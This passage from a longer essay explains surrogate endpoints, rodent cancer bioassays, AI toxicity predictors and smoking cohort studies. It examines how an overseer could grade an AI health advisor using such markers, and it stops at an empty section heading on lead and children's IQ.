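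### What a valid surrogate has to do

The biostatistician Thomas Fleming summarized such cases with the line "a correlate does not a surrogate make", in a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). The biostatistician Ross Prentice had set a requirement stricter than correlation in his 1989 paper, *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. He defined a valid surrogate as one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint.

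Statisticians usually express this definition as four conditions. Let Z be the treatment a person receives, S the surrogate, T the true endpoint, and P(T | S) the probability distribution of T among people with a given value of S. Fleming's example of a failure involves epoetin, a drug that raises haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. Kidney patients with low haematocrit die sooner, so researchers compared a standard dose with a high dose meant to restore haematocrit fully to normal.

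| Condition | In words | High-dose epoetin |
|---|---|---|
| P(S \| Z) ≠ P(S) | The treatment changes the surrogate | Met: haematocrit rose by almost 10 points |
| P(T \| Z) ≠ P(T) | The treatment changes the true endpoint | Met, in the wrong direction: the death rate was about 30% higher |
| P(T \| S) ≠ P(T) | The surrogate predicts the true endpoint | Met: in both groups, 10 more points went with a 30% lower risk of death |
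| P(T \| S, Z) = P(T \| S) | Among people with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference | Not met |

The fourth condition is the most important. If it had held, the high dose would have affected deaths only through the haematocrit it produced, and Fleming calculates that deaths should have fallen by at least a quarter. They rose because the drug also had another effect, probably blood clots. A correlation between marker and disease, however strong, establishes only the third condition.

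Checking the fourth condition requires data on the true endpoint, so for a chronic exposure, someone must already have waited for the disease at least once. The condition also requires a difference to be zero, and a study can fail to find a difference because it is too small. Fleming points out that even a perfect result could mislead, because a drug's unmeasured benefits and harms may cancel out. The surrogate would then seem to capture the drug's whole effect, and the next drug might have the harms without the benefits.

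An overseer would therefore like to validate a marker once and reuse it for many pieces of advice. Fleming calls this bridging and warns against it, citing torcetrapib. Changes in cholesterol had predicted the benefits of statins well, but they failed as a predictor for torcetrapib, which worked differently. He would ideally validate each marker separately for each class of treatment. When someone at the meeting asked whether a marker validated on drugs could support a health claim for a food, he said he might be more willing to accept it if the food and drug worked by the same mechanism. He added that foods may be less likely than drugs to have unexpected harms, but drugs may be more likely to have broad benefits beyond those the marker measures. Following his answer, an overseer could credit an AI advisor's dietary advice for improving a marker only if trials have validated that marker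 for something that works in the same way.

### How a better marker can go with worse health

In the worst case, a treatment improves a marker, and people with a better marker have better health, yet the treatment makes health worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013), by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, describes three ways this can happen.

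The treatment may cause harm that the marker doesn't reflect. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people with a certain condition die within ten years, and that a daily pill improves a marker that affects survival. The improvement prevents ten of those deaths, but the pill also damages the liver, which causes fifteen others, so 105 people die instead of 100. An overseer who sees only the marker would credit the advisor with saving ten lives, when the advice has led to five more deaths. Checking the marker more carefully wouldn't reveal the harm, because users with better readings do live longer than users with worse ones.

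CAST is probably an example of direct harm. The drugs raised the overall risk of death by 4.6 percentage points. If suppressing the extra heartbeats prevented some deaths, the drugs must have caused more than 4.6 points of harm in other ways. The best protection against direct harm is a comparison that counts all deaths and hospital admissions, though no comparison of ordinary size would detect small harms, as the preservative example showed.

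A marker may also correlate with a disease because the two share a cause. In an invented example, 4.0% of smokers who eat few vegetables get lung cancer. Smokers who eat many vegetables have habits, and perhaps other nutrients, that lower their risk by 2.3 points. They also have more beta-carotene in their blood, which raises it by 0.3 points. Their risk is 2.0%, so high beta-carotene looks protective. If an AI advisor therefore recommends beta-carotene capsules to the first group, their beta-carotene rises to the level of the vegetable eaters, but their risk rises to 4.3%. The ATBC researchers raised a similar possibility, that beta-carotene intake might be only a sign of a healthier way of life. Hormone therapy after the menopause is another well-known case.

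In an example from Fleming, pregnant women with HIV who have more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are much less likely to pass the virus to their babies, but raising their counts with the drug interleukin-2 made no difference to transmission. Before grading advice on any marker, an overseer should ask whether a randomised trial has ever deliberately changed the marker and found that health changed with it, because observational data cannot show this, even from millions of users.

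VanderWeele's remaining possibility is that the marker improves mainly in people for whom it matters little. Suppose 1,000 people follow advice to take a supplement for blood pressure. It lowers blood pressure by 10 points in 800 of them and raises it by 10 points in the other 200, so the average falls by 6. The 800 have healthy arteries, so the drop reduces their risk of a fatal stroke by only 0.1 percentage points each, which prevents 0.8 deaths. The 200 have weak arteries, so the rise increases their risk by 2 percentage points each, which causes 4 deaths. The supplement causes about three more deaths than it prevents, even though lower blood pressure is good for everyone in this example and the supplement changes nothing else.

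The possibility that a supplement raises blood pressure in some people deserves more attention with chatbots than it usually gets with drugs. A doctor may notice that a patient's pressure has gone up and stop the treatment, but a chatbot that recommended the supplement to a million people may never hear from them again. An overseer can look for the problem by checking blood pressure separately in the people at highest risk, since they may be a small part of the sample and an average over all users would hide the change.

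Markers can also miss a treatment's benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their white blood cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers considered judging the drug gamma-interferon by whether it improved this killing, partly because they did not want to give half the children three placebo injections a week. They instead ran a trial that counted infections. Fleming reports that the drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no effect on the marker. An overseer using the marker would have trained an AI advisor not to recommend a treatment that worked.

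### Markers that have earned their place

Surrogates do sometimes work. Doctors treat high blood pressure without waiting for each patient's stroke, and they are right to. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, a paper otherwise critical of surrogates, accepts blood pressure as a well-established marker for cardiovascular disease. Researchers have validated it for several classes of drugs that lower pressure in different ways, so the benefit very likely comes from the lower pressure itself. Support across drug classes is good evidence but no guarantee, as Fleming pointed out, since cholesterol seemed to have it too until torcetrapib.

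Fleming describes an analysis of 50 trials of early treatments to lower LDL cholesterol, including diets, hormones and the first statin. The treatments lowered LDL by about 10% and reduced deaths from heart disease, but deaths from other causes rose and overall survival did not improve. Later, more potent statins lowered LDL by about 30%, and people lived longer. Part of the lesson seems to be that a treatment's benefit through the marker has to be large compared with its other effects. This is discouraging for much everyday dietary advice, which tends to have small effects on markers.

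HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is a reliable marker because the virus causes the disease, so a drug that removes it from the blood is acting on the cause. But Fleming is confident in the marker only when the virus stays undetectable for a year in patients whose immune systems are already badly weakened. These patients would otherwise become ill fairly soon, so the marker saves less time than it would in people infected recently.

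He makes the same observation about colon cancer. An analysis of 18 trials found that treatments which delayed the cancer's return after surgery also extended survival in proportion, but a patient whose cancer has returned is close to the true endpoint. "Surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least", he concluded. This is a serious limitation for advice about chronic exposures, because a marker measured a few months after someone starts eating a preservative is very far from the true endpoint.

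Still, an overseer could use the good markers now. If an AI advisor helps people with high blood pressure choose between established drugs, the overseer can sensibly grade it on the change in their blood pressure, which can be measured within weeks. The same is true of LDL when the advice concerns statins. The overseer would need to keep a list of approved combinations of marker and treatment, and give no credit for any combination not on it.

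### How well regulators' markers have been tested

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has something close to such a list. It publishes a table of surrogate endpoints that have supported drug approvals or could support them, now with more than 200 entries. However, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, the table omits how strong the evidence for each marker is, and drug developers treat any marker on it as accepted.

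Joshua Wallach, Joseph Ross and colleagues looked for that evidence in *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024). They took 37 markers from the table, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer, and searched for meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, that tested whether treatments that improve the marker more also improve patients' health more. They found no such analysis for 22 of the markers. For the other 15 they found 54 analyses, covering 109 pairings of a marker with a health outcome. Of the 59 pairings with a reported correlation, only ten had at least one that met the researchers' standard for high strength, an R² of at least 0.72. An R² that high means that differences in the effect on the marker account for at least 72% of the differences in the effect on health.

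A missing analysis does not prove a marker useless, and the FDA may hold data that nobody has published. Ross told Craven (2024), in *Study*, that some markers are strong, such as a breathing test for chronic lung disease and protein in the urine for certain kidney diseases. But if an overseer used the FDA's table to reward an AI advisor, most of the rewards for chronic disease would rest on links between marker and outcome that no published analysis has shown to be strong. The rewards would probably also be too large. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* cites research showing that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overstate the benefit of treatment by more than 40%.

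Bone density shows how much work it can take to validate a short-term marker. Low density makes bones more likely to break, and doctors have measured it routinely since the 1980s. In 2013 a group of academics began a project called SABRE to find out whether drugs that raise density more also prevent more fractures. They needed no new experiments, because nearly every osteoporosis trial had already measured both. But the records were scattered among companies that had often merged or sold the rights, and it took until 2018 to collect and analyse individual data from more than 150,000 participants in 50 trials. The FDA accepted bone density as a surrogate on 19 December 2025, twelve years after the project began. The Institute for Progress says it is the only surrogate endpoint that has passed the FDA's formal qualification programme.

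At least one measure of bone density reached an R² above 0.65 for spine fractures, and at least one did for other fractures. SABRE's supporters call this strong, but a value just above 0.65 would fall short of the 0.72 that Wallach and colleagues required. The disagreement matters because an overseer would have to choose a cut-off before using any marker as a reward.

In the 1990s, researchers found that fluoride, used as an osteoporosis drug, made bones denser without preventing fractures. It changed the mineral itself, so the new bone was dense but brittle. The Institute for Progress regards fluoride as an exception, because nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act through the cells that build and break down bone. That seems fair for drugs, which companies now test in animals for this problem, but it is less reassuring for an AI advisor that answers questions about any supplement a user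 finds.

The other drug, odanacatib, did prevent fractures. Merck tested it on more than 16,000 women and then abandoned it because a later analysis showed more strokes. Measuring bone density could not have revealed the strokes, even if it predicted fractures perfectly. An 18-month trial of 500 to 1,000 people would probably have missed them too, because so few would have occurred. Part of the saving in time and patients therefore comes from giving up the chance to detect other harms, which are often the main concern with chronic exposures.

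### Combining several early measurements

Several markers together might capture everything a treatment does, even if no single marker can. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang developed this idea in *The Surrogate Index* (2019) to estimate the effects of job training on employment many years later without having to wait that long.

The method needs two data sets. The first comes from an experiment in which some people received the training and others did not, and contains only early results. The second may be purely observational and contains both the early results and the long-term outcome. Researchers use the second data set to build a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the early results. They then apply the formula to everyone in the experiment, and each person's predicted value is their surrogate index. The estimated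 long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' average indexes. For example, if the predicted share of time in work over nine years averaged 52% for trainees and 46% for the others, the estimated effect would be 6 percentage points.

The key assumption is Prentice's fourth condition with a whole set of measurements, written S₁ to Sₖ, in place of one:

P(T | S₁, …, Sₖ, Z) = P(T | S₁, …, Sₖ)

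Among people with the same early results, the training must make no further difference to later employment. This is easier to believe with several early measurements than with one, because a treatment that acts through more than one channel may affect different measurements. The method also assumes that the early measurements predict the long-term outcome equally well in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training experiment that had followed people for nine years, so they could compare the forecast with what happened. Employment rates from the first year and a half were enough to estimate the average effect over the nine years accurately. The standard error was also 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate, because the index removes much of the random variation in people's later careers.

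An overseer could copy the procedure. The prediction formula would come from a long-running health study that took blood samples from people at 40 and recorded their diseases until 70. The company would then randomly assign consenting users to two versions of its advisor, take the same blood measurements after a year, and compare the two groups' average predicted risk of disease. The people in the older study need not have used a chatbot or eaten the food in question. Five years into the trial, the overseer could also check whether the formula had correctly predicted the diseases that had appeared by then.

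I would expect it to work less well for health than for jobs, though.

Early and later employment are the same outcome measured at different times, and working this year gives a person experience that helps next year. A blood test is not so closely connected to a cancer thirty years later. If a preservative causes cancer through damage that none of the tests detect, the predicted risk will be the same for users who eat it and users who avoid it, and the overseer will conclude that the advice was harmless.

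Adding more measurements does not help if the formula gives one of them the wrong weight. An index fitted to the Finnish smokers on placebo would have linked higher blood levels of beta-carotene to less lung cancer. Applied to the men taking capsules, whose levels had risen 17-fold, it would have treated that rise as a benefit. An overseer can reduce this risk by leaving out any measurement that the advice changes directly. The overseer can also test the index on old trials such as ATBC and ILLUMINATE before using it to judge new advice or train an AI advisor, and reject it if it predicts fewer deaths on torcetrapib.

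## Animal studies, laboratory tests and the AI models trained on them

An overseer can take blood only from users who have already followed the advice, but animal studies can come earlier. Rats and mice live for two to three years, so researchers can expose them to a substance for most of their lives and count the cancers before any person takes it. An AI advisor's answer about whether a preservative causes cancer may rest on such a study, or on a computer model trained on many of them. These studies count actual cancers, but in rodents, so the result is still a surrogate endpoint for human health.

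### How a two-year rodent study works

The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Assessment of Technologies for Determining Cancer Risks From the Environment*, written for Congress in 1981, describes an animal cancer test whose design has changed little since. Researchers divide rats and mice about six weeks old into groups, each with 50 males and 50 females of each species. One group gets none of the chemical. Another gets the maximum tolerated dose, the most the animals can take with only minor signs of poisoning, and the remaining groups get a fraction of that, such as a half or a quarter. After about two years, pathologists examine some 30 organs and tissues under a microscope. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the 40,000 slides from one study would take a pathologist more than nine months to examine.

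The study can detect only large effects. If none of the 50 untreated male rats develops a certain tumour, at least five treated rats must develop it for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, in a test for an increase only. The Office of Technology Assessment also puts the practical limit at about 10%, or five animals in 50. If a chemical gave the tumour to 10% of rats, the treated group would have at least five cases only 57% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true risk must be about 13%.

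The preservative in the earlier example raised people's cancer risk by 0.2 percentage points. If rats were as sensitive as people and ate the same dose for their size, the preservative would cause one extra tumour in every ten groups of 50 rats. Researchers therefore raise the dose. If risk is proportional to dose, they would need at least 65 times the human dose to raise the excess from 0.2 to 13 percentage points. Real studies often use higher multiples. Two older rat studies of acrylamide, a chemical that forms when starchy food is fried or roasted, used 20 to 5,000 times the average human exposure, according to *The Coffee–Acrylamide Apparent Paradox*.

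A rat study that finds no harm, like a human study that finds none, shows only that any harm is probably below a certain size. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that if 100 treated animals have no more tumours than 100 untreated ones, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true excess is below 4.5%. If the animals received 1,000 times the human dose, people are as sensitive as the animals, and risk is proportional to dose, the chemical could still cause almost 10,000 cancers in the US population of the time.

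### Working down from high doses

To say anything about people, researchers have to extend the results to doses far below any they tested. They fit a curve to the tumour rates at high doses and read off the rate at a low one. The answer depends on which curve they choose. The Office of Technology Assessment compares three that all give tumours to half the animals at a dose of 1. Out of a million animals, they predict this many with tumours:

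| Curve | Dose 1 | Dose 1/4 | Dose 1/16 | Dose 1/100 | Dose 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 500,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 7,000 | 700 |
| Log-logistic | 500,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 260 |
| Log-normal | 500,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 | 500 | 3.5 |

No experiment of practical size could distinguish the one-hit curve from the log-normal curve at the three highest doses. But at a thousandth of the dose, the one-hit curve predicts 200 times as many tumours.

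The one-hit curve is almost a straight line at low doses, so halving the dose roughly halves the risk. The best argument for it is that many people get cancer anyway, so if a new carcinogen adds to processes already under way, even a tiny dose should add a proportionally tiny number of cases. The argument against it is that the body's defences, such as the enzymes that break down poisons and repair DNA, cope well with small doses but can be overwhelmed by large ones. For example, some chemicals seem to cause bladder tumours in animals only at doses high enough to form bladder stones, which nobody would reach by eating a normal diet. But to remove the risk completely, the body's defences would have to catch every molecule before it did any damage.

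In the 1970s the US National Center for Toxicological Research gave about 24,000 female mice various doses of 2-acetylaminofluorene, a chemical already known to cause liver and bladder cancer. The aim was to measure the dose that gives tumours to 1% of animals, so the study is called ED01, for "effective dose, 0.01".

Liver tumours rose almost in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a safe level. Bladder tumours seemed to begin only at doses above 60 parts per million in the diet and then increased steeply. When the statistician David Gaylor replotted the bladder results on a larger scale, he found that these tumours also increased with dose below 60 parts per million, but much more slowly.

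Even with so many mice, the researchers could not agree on a curve. Another analyst, Carlborg, calculated the dose that would cause liver cancer in one mouse in a million. The Weibull curve, which he thought fitted better, gave a dose 100 times higher than the one-hit curve did. Gaylor replied that several curves fitted about equally well but gave very different risks at doses below those tested.

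ED01 could not have detected the preservative's effect either. If mice developed that cancer as often as people do, the sample-size formula would require 154,000 animals in each of two groups, which in total is nearly 13 times as many mice as ED01 used. Even very large animal studies are subject to the same inverse-square rule as studies of people, and they don't show whether mice resemble people.

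### Harm in rats but not in people, and the reverse

In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin, then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market. Saccharin had caused bladder cancer in rats fed enormous amounts, and, as the Office of Technology Assessment explains, the law on food additives therefore required a ban. Later research traced the tumours to solid particles that formed in the rats' urine and injured the bladder lining, which then kept regrowing. Human urine has a different composition, and studies of people who used saccharin found no clear increase in bladder cancer. In 2000 the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens.

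Male rats make large amounts of a protein called alpha-2u-globulin. Some chemicals, including limonene, which gives orange peel its smell, bind to this protein so that it builds up in the kidneys and kills cells there. Tumours can form as the kidney repeatedly replaces the dead cells. Female rats make very little of the protein and people make none, so regulators disregard kidney tumours that arise this way. An AI advisor that assumed the tumours in male rats predicted cancer in people would needlessly warn people about orange juice.

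It is harder to say whether the rodent results for acrylamide apply to people. Acrylamide causes tumours in several organs of rats and mice, in one study even at the lowest dose tested. According to *Mode of action-based risk assessment of genotoxic carcinogens*, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that human studies did not indicate that it causes cancer in people. People may be less sensitive than rodents. But the lowest dose in that rodent study was still hundreds of times what people eat, and any excess of cancers at ordinary doses may be too small for the human studies to detect.

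Animal studies have also missed serious human carcinogens. Arsenic in drinking water causes skin, lung and bladder cancer. Doctors linked arsenic to skin cancer in the nineteenth century, but for most of the twentieth, researchers who gave it to animals failed to produce convincing tumours. They succeeded only when they changed the experiment, for example by exposing mice in the womb.

Tobacco smoke is a similar case. By the 1950s, studies of smokers had shown that it causes lung cancer, but in experiments over the following decades, rodents that breathed smoke developed few or no lung tumours. Rodents breathe through the nose, which filters out much of the smoke, and they take shallow breaths when it irritates them. Researchers reported clear increases in lung tumours only in the 2000s, after exposing rats and mice for most of their lives. If nobody had studied smokers, an AI advisor that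 relied on inhalation experiments in 1980 could have described smoking as probably safe for the lungs and cited real studies in support.

### How well animal results agree with each other and with people

The reproducibility of an animal test limits how well it can predict effects in humans. Gold, Wright and colleagues (1987), in *Reproducibility of results in "near-replicate" carcinogenesis bioassays*, looked at 70 cases in which researchers had tested the same chemical more than once, by the same route and in the same sex and strain of rodent. The published conclusions agreed in 61 of them (87%). In 2001 Eva Gottmann and colleagues compared less closely matched studies of 121 chemicals that a US government programme had tested and that also appeared in the general scientific literature. The overall verdicts agreed for only 57% of the chemicals.

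Both figures may well be right, because Gold and colleagues measured how repeatable a particular experiment is, while Gottmann's team measured whether the conclusion holds when the laboratory, strain and method change. The lower figure is probably more relevant to an overseer, because people differ from any laboratory strain far more than two rat strains differ from each other.

Comparing rats with mice offers another check on animal tests, since a finding that does not carry over from one rodent to the other is a poor guide to people. In the US programme, results in the two species agreed for about 75% of chemicals. Lin, Gold and Freedman (1995) show in *Carcinogenicity Tests and Interspecies Concordance* that the true agreement could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on how common errors are. Each study can miss a weak carcinogen or wrongly classify a chemical as carcinogenic, and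 these errors can create false agreement as well as false disagreement.

Drugs' effects in animals can be compared directly with their effects in people, because companies test drugs on animals first and then watch patients closely. *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000) covers 221 toxic effects that 150 drugs had caused in clinical trials. Each was serious enough to stop development, limit the dose, require monitoring or restrict who could take the drug. For 71% of the effects, at least one animal species had shown damage in the same organ. The figure was 43% counting only rodents and 63% counting only other animals, mainly dogs.

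The 71% is the share of known human harms that animals also showed, though people often quote it as the accuracy of animal tests. The survey left out drugs that harmed animals but not people, so a test that flagged every drug as toxic to every organ would score 100% on this measure. Olson and colleagues say that a full answer would need the missing cases too, and that collecting them was impractical.

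The survey also covers harms that appear quickly. More than half of the toxic effects emerged in the first phase of human trials, and 62 of them after a single dose. The match with animals fell from 75% for effects that appeared in the first phase to 58% in the second and 52% in the third, although the third had only 21 effects. Olson and colleagues also cite a review of 114 reactions so severe that companies withdrew the drugs from sale, of which only 6 had a counterpart in animals. They attribute this mostly to rare reactions in unusual patients, so it doesn't show that animals miss slow diseases. Still, none of these figures justifies an overseer in assuming a 71% match for a cancer that takes 30 years to develop.

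### Predicting the rat study instead of running it

A two-year rat study is slow and expensive, so drug regulators have asked whether shorter tests could replace it. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on testing rules, ran an unusually careful experiment to find out. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

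Companies with a two-year rat study planned or under way predicted its results in writing. They based their predictions on how the drug works, tests for DNA damage, signs of disturbed hormones or immunity, and tissue changes in rats treated for up to six months. They could not use interim results from the two-year study. Regulators from up to five agencies then made their own judgments, without knowing the company or the drug, before the study results were available. The final data set had 45 drugs.

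In 12 cases, at least one regulator agreed with the company that the drug was unlikely to cause cancer in rats or people. The regulators judged nine of these rat studies negative, two unclear and one positive. That is a higher share of negatives than the 24 among all 45 drugs, but 12 cases are few. In the positive case, the drug caused uterine cancer at doses not far above those patients take. Rats in the six-month study had already shown a marked increase in uterine weight, but neither the company nor the regulators had recognised this as a warning.

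Predicting tumours was harder. In another 12 cases, companies and at least one regulator expected the rats to develop tumours that would not matter for people. Only four of these studies were clearly positive, and some tumours appeared in unexpected organs.

In 12 of the 45 cases, all the regulators agreed with the company that the rat study would add nothing useful, so about 27% of the studies could have been avoided. The ICH changed its guideline in 2022 to allow this. The change seems sensible for many drugs. But the experiment validated one surrogate against another, because it compared six months of evidence with two years of rat evidence and did not follow any patients to see who developed cancer. Shorter evidence that predicted every rat tumour would also have predicted the bladder tumours that saccharin causes in rats. Bourcier and colleagues allow for this by letting experts discount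 tumours they consider irrelevant to people, but there are no human outcomes to confirm those judgments either.

The design is still worth copying for AI advisors. An overseer could ask an advisor to forecast the results of rat studies that are still running, then grade the forecasts within two years. The advisor could not have read the results during training, so the overseer would learn whether it can reason about toxicology it hasn't seen.

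### From chemical structure to a predicted label

AI toxicity predictors can estimate a chemical's toxicity before anyone has given it to an animal. The developer starts with chemicals that have already been tested and labels each one with the result, such as "carcinogenic in rats" or "not carcinogenic". Software converts each chemical's structure into numbers, often a list of ones and zeros that records which small groups of atoms it contains. Newer models can take the structure as a string of text or a network of atoms. Some developers add results from cell assays, laboratory tests on living cells that can show, for example, whether the chemical damages DNA or activates a hormone receptor. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the developer then checks it on chemicals held back from training. For a new chemical, the model usually outputs a probability that the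 test would be positive.

The Ames test is the oldest and most widely used of the quick laboratory tests. Researchers expose bacteria to a chemical and count mutations, since chemicals that damage DNA often cause cancer. In early reports, the test identified about 90% of carcinogens. An international programme then sent 42 chemicals to 12 laboratories without revealing what they were. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 80% of the carcinogens tested positive and about 80% of the harmless chemicals tested negative. How strongly a chemical caused mutations did not indicate how potent a carcinogen it was.

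With those percentages, how often a positive result is right depends on how common carcinogens are. If half of the chemicals tested are carcinogens, a positive result is right 80% of the time. If only one in ten is, then among 1,000 chemicals the test correctly flags 80 carcinogens and wrongly flags 180 harmless chemicals, so a positive result is right only 31% of the time. Developers train predictors on an unusual selection of chemicals. Slone and Ames report that about half of the chemicals tested in rodents are found to be carcinogens. Researchers tend to test chemicals they already suspect, and very high doses may cause tumours just by killing cells and forcing the survivors to divide. Among the chemicals users ask about, such as those in shampoo and bread, far fewer will be real carcinogens.

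The labels also concern mostly short-term harm. Google's TxGemma, a family of language models for drug development released in 2025, illustrates current practice. Although a general model, it matched or beat specialised models on 50 of 66 prediction tasks. Its training data give the dose that kills rats within days for more than 7,000 compounds, but show whether a compound causes cancer in rodents for fewer than 300. If a developer holds back a fifth of those for testing, fewer than 60 remain, and a score of 80% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. An overseer who saw only the average over many tasks could easily conclude that the model is good at predicting cancer.

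The Carcinogenic Potency Database holds further long-term data, from 6,540 experiments on 1,547 chemicals. But each of those chemicals took years to test, whereas laboratories can run cell assays on thousands of chemicals in far less time, so there will probably still be more data on quickly measured endpoints.

In April 2025 the US drug regulator, the FDA, announced a plan to phase out animal testing for monoclonal antibodies, which are drugs made from laboratory-grown immune proteins, and later for other drugs. The replacements include AI models of toxicity and tests on human cells and miniature organs. The FDA aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. Antibodies are a reasonable place to start because many of them act on human proteins that differ from the animal versions. But if companies run fewer long animal studies, AI developers will get fewer new labels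 for slow harms, and models that predict cancer will keep learning from old ones.

### The limit set by the labels

Suppose a predictor matches the animal test 87% of the time, and the animal test is right about people 80% of the time. The 80% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real figure for slow diseases. How often is the predictor right about people?

With yes-or-no answers, it is right in two situations. It may agree with an animal test that is right, or it may disagree with an animal test that is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probability is

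0.87 × 0.80 + 0.13 × 0.20 = 0.696 + 0.026 ≈ 0.72

The predictor is therefore right about 72% of the time, although its developer can truthfully advertise 87% accuracy. Even if it copied the animal test perfectly, it would be right only 80% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the predictor disagreed with the animal test only when the test was wrong, it would be right about people 93% of the time. If it disagreed only when the test was right, it would be right about people 67% of the time. Both predictors would agree with the animal test 87% of the time, so an overseer who has only animal results cannot tell them apart.

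A predictor that was always right about people would match the animal test only 80% of the time, so a leaderboard scored against animal results would rank it below a model that matched 87% of the time. An overseer who used the same score as a training reward would push an excellent predictor towards repeating the rat test's errors about people.

A model can in principle do better than its labels if their errors are random. Suppose nine similar chemicals all cause cancer in people, and each has an 80% chance of a correct label. A model that treats the nine alike and follows the majority has a 98% chance of getting them right, because the correct labels usually outnumber the wrong ones. Random errors are common in these data. Kreutz (2025) found that when researchers repeat animal tests that sort chemicals into hazard categories, the result falls in the same category between 15% and 94% of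 the time. Results varied most in a test for eye irritation, and the mild and moderate categories are generally the least repeatable. Kreutz concludes that because animal tests do not reliably reproduce their own results, nobody can expect new methods to match those results perfectly.

But averaging does not reduce a systematic error. If all nine chemicals bind to the kidney protein that only male rats make in quantity, all nine labels are wrong in the same direction, and the model will learn the mistake and be highly confident in it. An AI advisor that uses the model shares its error, and so does any grader that checks the advice against the same rat studies.

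### What human cells and stated uncertainty can add

Developers of newer methods can fairly reply that a model need not learn from animal tests alone. The food preservative AF-2 shows how other evidence can help. According to *The 10th anniversary of the publication of genes and environment*, Japanese manufacturers used it from 1965 in ham, sausages, tofu and sweet bean paste. It had caused no cancer in the first rats and mice tested. Other scientists then found that it damaged chromosomes in laboratory-grown human cells and caused mutations in bacteria. Those results led researchers to test it again, and it caused cancer in a different strain of mouse. Japan banned it from food in 1974.

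An AI advisor trained only on the first rodent studies would have classified AF-2 as safe, but one also trained on the cell tests could have flagged the conflict years before anyone could have counted cancers among people who ate the tofu. Human-cell tests are useful here because their errors have different causes from those of rat studies. Suppose half of a group of chemicals are harmful, and that an animal test and a human-cell test are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The tests will agree on 68% of the chemicals, and about 94% of those shared results will be right. The 32% on which they disagree most need further study.

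Independence is again a generous assumption, and tests on cells in a dish also miss some harms. The cells may lack the liver enzymes that turn some chemicals into their harmful form, although laboratories can add these. They usually live for weeks, so they cannot show how a tumour gets past the immune system over decades. A positive cell test is also little help in estimating how many people will fall ill at a given dose. AF-2 damaged chromosomes, a kind of harm that cell tests detect well. Arsenic mostly does not cause the kind of mutation that the Ames test detects, so that test alone would have missed it.

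The developer can also make the model report the uncertainty in its estimates. Tarazona (2026) criticises traditional risk assessment for fixed thresholds that label one dose safe and a slightly higher one unsafe. It proposes combining cell tests, knowledge of how chemicals cause disease, and realistic exposures into a probability distribution of harm, with separate estimates for groups such as pregnant women and people who are already ill. For the preservative, such an advisor might report that rats showed no tumours at 100 times the usual dose, that the study could have missed an excess of up to 4.5% at that dose, and that nobody has yet tested it on human cells. This is much more useful than "safe", and an overseer can check each part against the original studies.

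A stated probability can still be wrong. If a model gives many chemicals a 30% chance of causing cancer in people, about 30% of them should do so. This can be checked only with chemicals whose human effects are known, and there are few of them. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that of the 422 chemicals and processes the International Agency for Research on Cancer had reviewed by 1979, only 60 had both human and animal evidence that the agency could evaluate. The agency has reviewed many more since, but small numbers are still a problem. If the model gave ten chemicals a 30% chance, finding anywhere from one to five carcinogens among them would be unsurprising. More animal experiments cannot increase the number of chemicals with known human effects, because establishing those effects requires studies of people who were exposed.

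## Population studies as a check on advice

Smoking is the clearest example of statistical harm found by studying exposed people. In 1951 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill sent a questionnaire about smoking to doctors across the United Kingdom. About two thirds of the male doctors (34,439) gave usable answers. Doctors have to stay on the medical register to practise, so the researchers could easily find out which had died. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) follows the men to 2001, by which time more than 25,000 had died.

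### Smoking and British doctors

The excess of lung cancer among smokers was clear by 1954, three years into the study, because the effect is so large. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reports that lung cancer killed about 249 in every 100,000 current cigarette smokers each year, compared with 17 in every 100,000 men who had never smoked. The relative risk is therefore about 15. At those rates, a study needs roughly 1,300 men per group over three years to detect the excess, compared with 154,000 people per group over a lifetime for the preservative.

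The effect on deaths from all causes took far longer to measure. In the 1950s, smokers aged 70 to 89 died at only 1.16 times the rate of non-smokers of the same age. By the 1990s the ratio was 2.83. Men who were old in the 1950s had grown up when few people smoked cigarettes, so most had not smoked heavily all their lives, and the researchers had to wait for a generation that had done so to grow old. Their 40-year results, published in 1994, suggested that smoking eventually kills about half of those who never give up, and they wrote that the results of the first 20 years had "substantially underestimated the hazards". An overseer who used the study to grade an AI advisor in 1960 would have judged it alarmist for estimating that smoking kills about half of lifelong smokers.

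The same data could mislead an advisor about quitting smoking. Men who quit between the ages of 55 and 64 had a slightly higher death rate at those ages than men who kept smoking, since some of them quit because they were already ill (reverse causality). In the long run, stopping at 60 added about three years of life, and stopping at 30 added about ten.

### Lead and children's IQ

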